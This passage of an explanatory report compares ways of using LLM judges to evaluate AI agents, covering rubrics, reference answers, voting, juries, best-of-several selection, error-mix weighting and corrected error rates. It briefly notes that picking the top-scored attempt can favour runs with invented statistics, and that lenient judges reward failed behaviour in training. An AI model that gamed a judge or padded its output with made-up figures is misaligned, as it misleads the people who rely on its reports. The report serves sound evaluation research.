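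*Time to REFLECT* recommends rubrics tailored to each task. For example, an item on the comparison outside the Port Ellery zone would direct the judge to an omission it might miss when giving a general "coverage" score. However, someone must anticipate the error to write such an item.

Verma and colleagues used AgentJudgeBench, their benchmark of planned tool calls, to compare a structured prompt, which asks for a separate score on each measure, with a free-form one. When Qwen3-32B judged plans by Llama 3.3 70B with the reference plan available, the structured prompt raised the judge's alignment with the scoring program by 4.8 to 6.5 points. When QwQ-32B judged plans by SmolLM3-3B, the structured prompt raised alignment by 3.9 points on easy requests and 2.4 on medium ones, but the free-form prompt was 0.8 points better on hard requests.

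These gains could have come mainly from fewer undeserved penalties rather than from the judge finding more errors. Always answering "correct" would have given an alignment of about 96%, 93% and 85% on Llama 3.3 70B's easy, medium and hard plans. The free-form judge scored below all three figures, so it must have penalised some sound work. The structured prompt raised its scores to slightly above them.

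### A correct reference

A reference answer helped GPT-4 grade mathematics in the 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues. Verma and colleagues had each judge score tool plans with and without the correct plan as a reference, and the effect was mixed. The table uses their published averages to show how much the reference changed each judge's alignment with the program, in percentage points.

| Judge | Choice of tools | Argument names | Order | Coverage | Overall |
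|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | +6.5 | −0.1 | +4.9 | +2.4 | +3.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +6.6 | −0.2 | +3.5 | +1.9 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +3.2 | −1.7 | −2.1 | +1.4 | +0.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −11.0 | −0.2 | +6.9 | +3.0 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.9 | +0.2 | −8.4 | +3.0 | −1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.3 | −0.1 | −16.2 | +1.0 | −3.9 |

The reference helped QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B most in judging the choice of tools, where a judge can compare two lists and see which tools are missing or unnecessary. The losses for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came almost entirely from judging the order of the tools.

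Verma and colleagues attribute these losses to the two judges penalising plans that would work equally well but followed a different order from the reference. References do carry this risk, but the scoring program also marks down a plan that changes the order, as it did with the plan for checking an unusual purchase. A judge that did the same would usually agree more closely with the program. The explanation therefore works only if the judges were even stricter than the program or penalised plans that it accepts.

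In the published case studies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the reference had the opposite effect and made the judge too lenient. In one, a user asks whether a cloud bill will exceed the budget, and the agent's first tool call needs a predicted trend that it doesn't have yet. Gemini flagged this when it judged without the reference, but with the reference it described the two tools as independent and gave their order full marks. Verma and colleagues chose the cases from runs where the reference led to too high a score, so the cases don't show which problem is more common.

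Verma and colleagues tested whether the judges were using the content of the reference by replacing the reference with the correct plan for a different request. If a judge compares the plan closely with the reference, its judgments should change a lot when the reference is wrong. The table gives alignment on hard requests planned by Llama 3.3 70B.

| Judge | No reference | Correct reference | Wrong reference |
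|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.6% | 78.9% | 78.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 84.4% | 84.6% | 84.6% |

Gemini lost the same amount with either reference. Verma and colleagues conclude that it anchors on any reference, whatever the content, while QwQ-32B relies on its own reasoning when the reference makes no sense. The wording of the prompt may also have made Gemini grade more strictly. Verma and colleagues describe the instruction to give full marks by default as part of the prompt without a reference. If the prompt with a reference lacks that instruction, the comparison changes both the reference and the instruction.

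The figures in this test also differ from the main results, where QwQ-32B scored 87.5% and Gemini 82.2% on the same agent's hard requests with the correct reference. The exact match between Gemini's two scores is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

The wrong-reference test is still useful for teams that give their judge reference answers. If replacing the reference with a wrong answer barely changes the scores, the judge is probably not using the reference as intended. Teams can also state in the reference which steps can be done in a different order and which tools are interchangeable.

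### Written reasoning and temperature

AgentJudgeBench and *Time to REFLECT* seem to point to different answers about whether a judge should reason in writing before it gives a score. AgentJudgeBench tested QwQ-32B with its extended reasoning on and off in 24 comparisons across four agents, and no result changed by more than 0.3 points. In *Time to REFLECT*, rubrics helped more when the judge first wrote two or three sentences about strengths and weaknesses, but mainly when stronger judges assessed reports. The effect on trajectories was mixed.

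The difference in tasks may explain this, because checking a short plan for the right tools requires little reasoning, while judging a report requires weighing many claims. The measures also differ. Extra false alarms can offset extra detections in an alignment score, so AgentJudgeBench's result is good evidence that reasoning did not improve the average score on tool plans, but not that detection stayed the same.

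Temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, also had little effect on average alignment. When Verma and colleagues tried three settings between 0.3 and 1.0, Qwen3-32B's results varied by at most 0.6 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by at most 0.25.

Individual verdicts can still change when the average does not. In the mobile-agent study, the simple judge assessed the same 100 runs three times. Its verdict changed on 6 runs with GPT-5-mini and on 4 with Gemini 3 Flash, even though the temperature for Gemini was set to zero. A low temperature therefore does not guarantee repeatable verdicts, and neither study shows that changing the temperature helps with any particular type of error.

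### Repeated votes and juries

If verdicts vary, a natural remedy is to ask several times and take the majority. Suppose a judge catches a particular error with probability p on each attempt, independently of its other attempts. A majority of three will catch it with probability

3p² − 2p³

If a judge has an 80% chance of catching an error, a majority vote over three independent runs raises that to about 90%, but if the chance is 20%, voting lowers it to about 10%. Majority voting therefore corrects occasional slips but makes a judge even less likely to catch an error it usually misses.

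The results in *trajectory-judge* fit this. Mohammadi took three samples from the step-checking judge and used the majority verdict. Judging each run took 30 seconds instead of 10, but recall was 84%, compared with 86% for a single pass. The three samples agreed on 357 of the 400 runs. The vote missed 42 of the 50 invented promises. In 32 of those 42, none of the samples had flagged the run, so no voting rule could have caught the error.

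One sample had flagged each of the other 10 runs. Flagging a run whenever any sample did would have raised recall on invented promises from 16% to 36%, and the false alarm rate from 1% to 2%. If 5% of runs contained errors, precision would fall from 82% to 70%. Mohammadi chose this rule after seeing the votes, so it needs testing on new runs.

A jury of different models does not necessarily do better than a single judge. Verma and colleagues combined the scores of all six judges and got an alignment of 79.5% on hard requests without a reference, while GPT-5.4 alone got 79.8%. The judges gave the same score 92.6% of the time, which Verma and colleagues attribute mainly to the prompt's default of full marks. Combining scores cannot remove the bias that comes from telling every judge to assume a plan is correct.

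The mobile-agent study shows more clearly which mistakes judging methods share. It ran five existing methods on two models and collected the agent runs that at least four of the five judged wrongly.

| Model behind the judges | Failed runs approved | Successful runs rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 18 | 30 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 71 | 7 | 78 |
| In both groups | 17 | 5 | 22 |

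Judges built on Qwen2.5-VL-72B often overlooked a condition in the user's request or approved half-finished work. For example, they approved a run in which the agent opened a parking lot on a map without checking that it was the nearest, and another in which the agent typed a note but never saved it. Judges built on GPT-5-mini were more likely to reject good runs, often because the last screen did not show the result.

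Adding a different model to a jury helps only if it catches failures the first one misses. Nearly all the GPT-5-mini judges approved 18 failed runs, and nearly all the Qwen judges also approved 17 of those, so adding Qwen would do little to catch them. Adding GPT-5-mini to a Qwen jury looks more useful, because at least two of the five GPT-5-mini judges gave the right verdict on 54 of the 71 failures that the Qwen judges approved.

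A jury also lets the evaluator choose how strict to be. The study combined all six of its judging methods, each running on GPT-5-mini, and varied the number of votes needed to approve a run. The figures below for recall and false alarms are calculated from the study's published rates, and are approximate because the study excluded runs with a missing verdict.

| Rule | Failed runs caught | Successful runs rejected |
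|---|---|---|
| Simple judge alone | 86% | 5% |
| Approve with 3 of 6 votes | 88% | 7% |
| Approve with 4 of 6 votes | 92% | 16% |
| Approve with 5 of 6 votes | 96% | 33% |

The three-vote rule is right on about 91% of runs, almost the same as the simple judge alone, but the six methods together process about 17 times as much text and image data. The jury is therefore mainly useful for setting a stricter standard. The opposite rule, which rejects a run only when several judges agree, can reduce false alarms.

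Strictness may matter most when the verdicts serve as rewards in training, because approving a failed run rewards the behaviour that caused the failure. The study trained a phone agent with GPT-5.2 or Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the judge. Both judges were 88.8% accurate, but a larger share of GPT-5.2's approvals were correct. At its best, the agent trained with GPT-5.2 completed 42.6% of easy tasks, compared with 39.9% for the agent trained with Qwen. This is only weak evidence for the stricter judge, because the two agents performed equally well on the full set of tasks at the end of training.

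### Picking the best of several runs

Systems that make several attempts at a task often deliver the one with the highest score. *Time to REFLECT* tested this kind of selection by grouping each clean run with four to seven flawed copies. The judge succeeded only if it scored the clean run strictly higher than every copy. Accuracy was lower than with single pairs, and the drop was largest for trajectories.

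Some of this fall is inevitable. A judge that scored at random without ties would choose correctly 50% of the time between two runs, 20% of the time among five and 12.5% among eight. A judge with real ability also has more chances to fail in a larger group. If it had a 55% chance of scoring the clean run above each copy, and the comparisons were independent, it would score the clean run highest 9% of the time among five runs and 1.5% among eight. The true figures would be higher, because all the comparisons share the clean run's score. But the judge fails if even one copy ties with or outscores the clean run, so it needs very high pair accuracy to select reliably from a large group.

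REFLECT's test is harsher than ordinary use in one respect, because its candidates are nearly identical, whereas separate attempts at a task usually differ much more. Choosing the copy with a wrong verb ending counts as a complete failure.

In ordinary use, a greater concern is that choosing the highest-scoring attempt removes only the errors the judge detects, and could make some of the others more common. If a judge rewards specific figures without checking them, an attempt with invented statistics has an advantage over an honest one, and this advantage matters more as the number of attempts rises.

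Direct comparison can help separate close candidates, as it did for the tied pairs in Landesberg's study. An evaluator could score all the attempts and then compare only the leaders, showing each pair in both orders to reduce position bias. Comparison is not possible with only one run to judge.

In REFLECT, the most accurate settings tended to be the most expensive, particularly pairwise judging with written reasoning. Judges delivered less accuracy per dollar on trajectories than on reports because trajectories are longer and harder to judge. The comparisons are among commercial models, so part of the benefit may come from a better model rather than a costlier method.

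In the mobile-agent study, more elaborate judging methods used more tokens without being more accurate. With GPT-5-mini, the study's simple judge used about 3,500 tokens per run and was right on 90.8% of runs. A method adapted from SPA-Bench, another mobile benchmark, used 21,900 tokens and was right on 90.6%. WebJudge, which rates each screenshot separately before reaching a verdict, used 70,700 tokens and was right on 87.6%.

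### Matching the method to the error

| Choice | Errors it helps to catch | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Show all steps and check each one | Skipped checks, wrong amounts, unsuitable tool calls | The judge may still accept false claims in the final reply |
| Rate one step or passage at a time | Repeated searches, missing evidence, poor expression | False alarms add up over a long run |
| Rate the whole run or report | Shallow reflection, topic drift | Small errors may not change the score |
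| Use a rubric | Errors in reports, especially those a rubric item names | Accuracy on reasoning may fall |
| Supply a correct reference | Missing or unnecessary tools | The judge may misuse it, especially when assessing order |
| Ask for written reasoning | Errors in reports, with a strong judge and a rubric | Extra cost for little gain on short tool plans |
| Take a majority of repeated votes | Errors that the judge already catches more than half the time | Errors that it usually misses become even harder to catch |
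| Use a jury of different models | Errors that some members catch reliably | Shared instructions or weaknesses produce shared mistakes |
| Compare the leading attempts directly | Small differences that separate scores miss | The winner may still contain errors that the judge cannot detect |

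## Why one overall score misleads, and what to report instead

A judge's overall accuracy is a weighted average of its accuracy on each type of error:

overall accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

Here aᵢ is the judge's accuracy on error type i, and wᵢ is that type's share of the test cases. The test builder chooses these shares, which may only reflect how many usable cases of each type the builder could make. If a team's agent makes the same errors in different proportions, the judge with the best published score may not be the best one for that agent.

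### Changing the error mix

On tool use in *Time to REFLECT*, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 70 of 132 pairs and GPT-5.4 on 67, but Opus's lead comes entirely from one category.

| Judge | Wrong tool | Faulty call or irrelevant result | Claim the sources do not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 of 11 | 33 of 67 | 28 of 54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 of 11 | 37 of 67 | 20 of 54 |

Changing the weights but keeping these results changes the ranking.

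| Share of each category, in the same order | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 8%, 51%, 41% (REFLECT's own mix) | 53.0% | 50.8% |
| One third each | 61.0% | 61.1% |
| 10%, 70%, 20% | 53.0% | 55.2% |

In the last row, for example, Claude Opus 4.7's score is 0.10 × 9/11 + 0.70 × 33/67 + 0.20 × 28/54 = 53.0%. If the first two categories keep their relative sizes, Claude Opus 4.7 leads only when unsupported claims make up more than about 30% of the errors. The share could easily be lower than that for an agent that mostly fills in booking forms, and could be far higher for one that mostly summarises documents.

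The two judges differ by only 1, 4 and 8 pairs in the three categories. Chance could explain any of these gaps, so the example doesn't establish which judge is better for either agent. It does show that a team can learn very little from a 2-point lead until it knows its own error mix, which it can estimate by having people label a random sample of its agent's runs.

### Combining reasoning, tool use and reports

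The differences between the three parts of REFLECT are much larger. The last column below pools all the pairs, which *Time to REFLECT* does not do.

| Judge | Reasoning (140 pairs) | Tool use (132 pairs) | Reports (200 pairs) | All (472 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% | 43.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% | 41.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% | 40.9% |
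| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% | 35.4% |

Claude Opus 4.7 scores 26 points higher than GPT-OSS-120B as a judge of tool use, but 26 points lower as a judge of reasoning. Gaps this large are very unlikely to be due to chance, although different tie rates could account for part of them. A team that chose Claude Opus 4.7 for its tool-use score would be using the weaker of the two judges if it also used it to check reasoning.

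Pooling can also make very different judges look similar. GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-120B are only two pairs apart over the whole benchmark, but GPT-5.4 succeeded on 31 more tool-use pairs, while GPT-OSS-120B succeeded on 12 more reasoning pairs and 17 more report pairs. A team that can afford two judges could use GPT-5.4 for tool use and GPT-OSS-120B for reasoning and reports.

### Small samples

Splitting results by error type leaves fewer cases for each success rate. For wrong-tool errors, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 10 of 11 pairs (91%) and GPT-5.3-Codex on 7 of 11 (64%). Eleven pairs are too few to estimate the true rates precisely, so an exact 95% interval around each result is wide. The interval excludes a true rate only if that rate would produce a count at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, less than 2.5% of the time.

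| Result | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 11 | 91% | 59% to 99.8% |
| 7 of 11 | 64% | 31% to 89% |

Both judges read the same 11 pairs, so comparing their results pair by pair is more informative than comparing their intervals. The evidence for GPT-5.4 would be strongest if it succeeded on every pair that GPT-5.3-Codex did, plus three more. Even that result could be chance, because when two equally good judges differ on three pairs, all three differences favor the same judge a quarter of the time.

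If the true rate is near 50%, a team needs about 100 cases of an error type to get an interval of ±10 percentage points. No error type in REFLECT has more than 40 pairs, and 40 pairs give an interval of about ±15 points. Comparing two rates takes even more cases. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) calculates that distinguishing a false-alarm rate of 20% from one of 30% takes about 292 clean responses in each group.

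### Precision when errors are rare

Suppose a share π of an agent's runs contain an error, and the judge has recall r and false-alarm rate f. Out of N runs, the judge correctly flags Nπr and wrongly flags N(1 − π)f, so

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The reply-only judge in *trajectory-judge* caught 61% of faulty runs and wrongly flagged 33% of fault-free ones. Three-quarters of the test runs contained a fault, and 85% of the judge's flags were right. If only 5% of runs contained a fault, 9% of its flags would be right at the same rates.

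The step-checking judge had a recall of 86% and raised no false alarms, but its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. The last column below shows its precision at that rate.

| Runs with a fault | Reply-only judge | Step-checking judge, if it flags 3.6% of clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 85% | 99% |
| 20% | 32% | 86% |
| 5% | 9% | 55% |
| 1% | 2% | 19% |

A team that expects few errors therefore needs many clean test runs. To show that a judge's false-alarm rate is below 0.5%, the team would need about 740 clean runs with no false alarms.

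These calculations assume that recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same outside the test, which may not be true if the test cases are unusually hard. Crayton studied an automatic scorer that flags chatbots for making claims about invented films, cities and scientists. After a neutral follow-up question, 67% of the scorer's flags were right in a deliberately difficult sample, compared with 23 of 24 in a balanced one. The reference labels came from another language model, Mistral Large 3, so both figures are approximate.

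### Reducing false alarms at MagicSchool

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how false alarms overwhelmed analysts at MagicSchool, which sells AI products for schools. The company's 21 judges each flag one kind of failure in an AI response, such as a factual error or excessive praise, and analysts read the flags to decide whether a product needs changing. A second model re-examined 140,000 flags from six months of use and did not confirm 94% of them.

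The team made three changes:

- **Unanimous votes.** Most of the judges now assess a response up to three, four or five times, and flag it only if every attempt finds a failure.
- **A separate model choice for each judge.** The team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for most judgments of tone and teaching quality, and GPT-5.4 for most structural checks.
- **Softer rubrics.** Many judges now flag only failures that are unambiguous or affect most of the response. Previously, three phrases of praise close together were enough for a flag.

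The team measured the effect by running 21 judges on each of 2,482 synthetic cases, about 52,000 checks in total. Before the changes, the judges raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were right, a precision of 0.6%. Their average false-alarm rate was under 8%, but real failures were so rare that false flags still far outnumbered correct ones. After the changes, the judges raised 88 flags, of which 43 were right, a precision of 49%.

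A judge could also reach high precision by flagging almost nothing. To guard against this, the team wrote 570 severe failures, between 12 and 79 for each judge, and had people confirm that each was unmistakable. The new judges caught all of them. Not all of the old judges had, and the old judge for mathematical errors had caught only 73%. One new judge was tested on only 12 failures, so its true catch rate could still be as low as 74%.

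This is good evidence that the judges still detect blatant failures after the changes, but it does not cover milder ones, where requiring unanimity is riskier. If a judge detects a borderline failure 80% of the time, five independent attempts will all detect it only 33% of the time.

The improvement in precision may also be smaller on new data. Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge that they tuned the judges on the same 2,482 cases and that their two audits used different methods. They checked the 4,002 old flags with a combination of fixed rules and human review, while people checked all 88 new ones. This difference could partly explain why the number of correct flags rose from 24 to 43, although they had also made nine of the rubrics stricter about certain failures.

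The 49% averages judges that performed very differently. All 20 flags for incomplete answers were false alarms, while all 16 for malformed responses and all 14 for truncated ones were correct. Analysts who knew this could act on truncation flags immediately and leave incomplete-answer flags until last.

### Defects without a category

A judge's verdict can also miss an error because the rubric has no suitable place to record it. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent searches the menu, fills a cart and must get the customer's explicit confirmation before placing an order. A program generated test conversations in English and Mandarin, each with five to nine customer messages.

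An LLM judge gave each conversation a pass or fail on three points: understanding the customer's intent, keeping to the brand's voice and personalising the service. It could also write a note about a suspected bug. A separate release gate then determined whether the conversation passed overall.

In one batch, the gate passed all 100 conversations. Human reviewers checked the same conversations, including the agent's tool calls, and confirmed 23 distinct defects. The gate caught none of the 23, which is consistent with a true recall of up to about 15%.

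In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 described problems with confirming an order or keeping track of the cart. The rubric had no category for either, and the judge recorded 113 of the 114 under brand voice. In one test, the customer mentions a dairy allergy and then asks the agent to confirm the order anyway. The agent should check the cart for dairy first, but the judge's result for this type of conversation appeared under brand voice.

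The low marks for brand voice had no effect, because the gate did not use the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, returned nothing or broke a fixed rule. All 220 conversations passed. In an earlier set of 381, the gate failed 121, all because the agent returned no response.

Zhang and colleagues found 30 kinds of defect that recurred across their batches. Half concerned tracking the order, enforcing safeguards, recovering from problems or customer safety, and the rubric had no category for any of these four subjects.

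They conclude that the judge usually noticed the defects but the system discarded its observations. The code and logs are strong evidence that the gate ignored the judge, but the evidence that the judge's notes were right is much weaker. The 125 notes cover 57% of the conversations, and nobody checked them against human labels. Two people independently labelled a sample of 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output. One found defects in 15 (19%) and the other in 9 (11%). If that sample is typical, many of the notes were false alarms, and failing every conversation with a note would have blocked many good ones.

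The count of 23 defects is also limited because it relies on one analyst and on test conversations that deliberately over-represent difficult situations, such as cancellations and complex dietary requests. Zhang and colleagues propose adding the missing categories and connecting them to the gate, but have not yet tested this. As a simple precaution, other teams can include an "other" category in the rubric and have someone read its entries regularly.

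### Estimating the true error rate

A team that knows its judge's recall and false-alarm rate can use them to correct the judge's flag rate. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges. If p is the share of all runs that the judge flags, then

p = πr + (1 − π)f = f + π(r − f)

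Solving for π gives the corrected estimate of the true error rate:

π = (p − f) / (r − f)

For example, if a judge with a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% flags 17% of runs, the estimated error rate is (0.17 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 10%.

In practice, the team has to estimate r and f from runs that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a judge catches 70% of wrong answers and wrongly rejects 10% of right ones. Even with unlimited unlabelled answers, the team would need about 200 labelled ones to get a 95% interval narrower than 10 points.

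The correction becomes unreliable when its denominator, r − f (Youden's J), is small. An error of 2 points in the flag rate changes the estimate by about 3 points if J is 0.7 and by 20 points if J is 0.1.

The estimate can be negative if the judge flags a smaller share of runs than its supposed false-alarm rate. This happened in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, a 2026 study of recommendations for items that may not exist in a catalogue. The study had only three labelled out-of-catalogue items for one film collection, and three of its four corrected rates for that collection were negative.

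The correction can't work for the ordering agent's gate. The gate didn't respond to quality defects, so its recall and false-alarm rate for them are both zero, and the formula becomes 0/0. The number of defects has to come from a separate check, such as human review.

### Two equally faulty agents

The correction can also fail with a fairly good judge if the judge's recall differs between error types. As an invented example, suppose a judge catches 90% of wrong values in tool calls but only 30% of unsupported claims, and flags 10% of clean runs. A team measures its recall as 60% on a labelled set with equal numbers of both errors. The team then uses the judge on two agents that each make an error in 20% of runs, but with a different mix of the two error types.

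| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 20% | 20% |
| Share of errors that are wrong values | 80% | 20% |
| Share of errors that are unsupported claims | 20% | 80% |
| Judge's real recall on this agent | 78% | 42% |
| Runs that the judge flags | 23.6% | 16.4% |
| Estimate after the correction | 27.2% | 12.8% |

Agent B looks better only because it makes more of the errors that the judge misses. The correction doubles the false gap, from 7.2 to 14.4 percentage points. If the team used each agent's own recall, 78% for A and 42% for B, it would get the correct figure of 20% for both.

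Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays accurate when only the overall error rate changes between the labelled set and real use, and *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirms this, with an average bias below 0.7 points. But both results depend on the judge's recall and false-alarm rate staying the same. Those rates can change when the mix of errors changes, even if the overall error rate doesn't.

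Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a real example in which using the same judge error rates for two models led to the wrong conclusion. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro exam benchmark, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. But based on the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, Gemma scored 12.7 points lower than Qwen. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49).

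The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but 0.09 for Gemma's. Measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model removed the false lead, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. Another method, PPI++, starts from the human labels for each model and gives the judge less weight when it is unreliable. It identified the better model but estimated that model's lead at 15 points, about three times the true figure.

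Newer judges are also more lenient towards some agents than others. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) compares a Claude agent with one built on GPT-4o in airline and retail conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 was more lenient towards the Claude agent's failures, while GPT-6 Sol favoured the GPT-4o agent. With only two agents, this could reflect a difference in their ability rather than a preference for a judge's own model family, and GPT-5 mini didn't fit that preference because it was harder on the GPT-4o agent. Combining four judges partly cancelled these biases, but the result depended on how the study counted two-to-two splits. In the retail comparison, the error was 0.5 points when splits counted as rejections and 8.3 points when they counted as acceptances.

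The same distortion can affect a comparison of the same models under two conditions. Crayton's scorer had an overall F1 score of 0.916, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six kinds of prompt. In a separate test on matched cases, a follow-up expressing confidence in the chatbot's knowledge increased unsupported claims by 9.3 points compared with a neutral follow-up, according to the scorer's labels. The increase was 2.3 points according to the reference labels, which could be due to chance.

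*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends correcting an agent's score only when the labelled runs are representative of that agent, and otherwise reporting a range. In the invented example, a team that doesn't know each agent's mix of errors can say only that the judge's recall is between 30% and 90%. That puts the true error rate between 17% and 68% for Agent A and between 8% and 32% for Agent B. These ranges are too wide to rank the agents, but both contain the true rate of 20%. To narrow them, the team would have to label a random sample of each agent's runs.

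### A reporting template

Several recent papers list what to report about a judge. Fiedler recommends reporting its error rates with uncertainty intervals, and doing so separately for each model when comparing models. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends reporting the judge's exact model version and prompt, and how researchers sampled the cases that people labelled. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) also recommends reporting how researchers handled refusals and malformed answers.

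The template below combines these items with results by error type. The example is the step-checking judge from *trajectory-judge*.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Judge model, settings and date | Qwen2.5 14B at temperature 0, on Ollama 0.30.11, August 2026 |
| What the judge saw | The customer's request, every step with the tools' responses, and the final reply |
| What the judge had to do | Check each step against a written procedure |
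| Source of the test cases | Scripted runs from one simulated support desk, each flawed run with one planted fault |
| Recall on each of the four faults that leave the reply unchanged | 50 of 50 (93% to 100%) |
| Recall on early stops | 48 of 50 (86% to 99.5%) |
| Recall on invented promises | 9 of 50 (9% to 31%) |
| False alarms on clean runs | 0 of 100 (0% to 3.6%) |
| Ties and reversals | No reversals in 251 pairs, so every failure was a tie |
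| Error mix in the test | Six types in equal numbers, with faults in 75% of runs |
| Error mix in natural runs | 13 known faults in 60 runs, all early stops, though the checks could not detect two of the six types |
| Precision if 5% of runs have a fault | 55% to 100%, given the interval for false alarms |
| Invalid answers | 34 verdicts named a step that did not exist, and counted as failures to locate the fault |
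| Repeatability | 8 of 400 verdicts changed on a newer version of Ollama |

For a judge that gives scores, the row on ties should list how often, across all pairs, the clean run scored higher, how often the two versions tied, and how often the flawed copy scored higher. A report can still include an overall figure if it states the weight given to each kind of error, so that readers can recalculate the figure for their own mix of errors.

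The date and software version matter because a judge's verdicts can change even when its instructions stay the same. The reply-only judge gave a different verdict on 111 of the 400 runs after the same software update. At MagicSchool, an upgrade to one judge's model cut the share of responses that passed its factual-accuracy check from 97% to 11% in a day, and the team had to investigate before it could rule out a real decline.

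Results broken down by error type can still hide differences between cases. For example, the voucher sentence accounts for most of the step-checking judge's success on invented promises. Publishing the individual cases and verdicts, as Mohammadi did, lets readers find such patterns.
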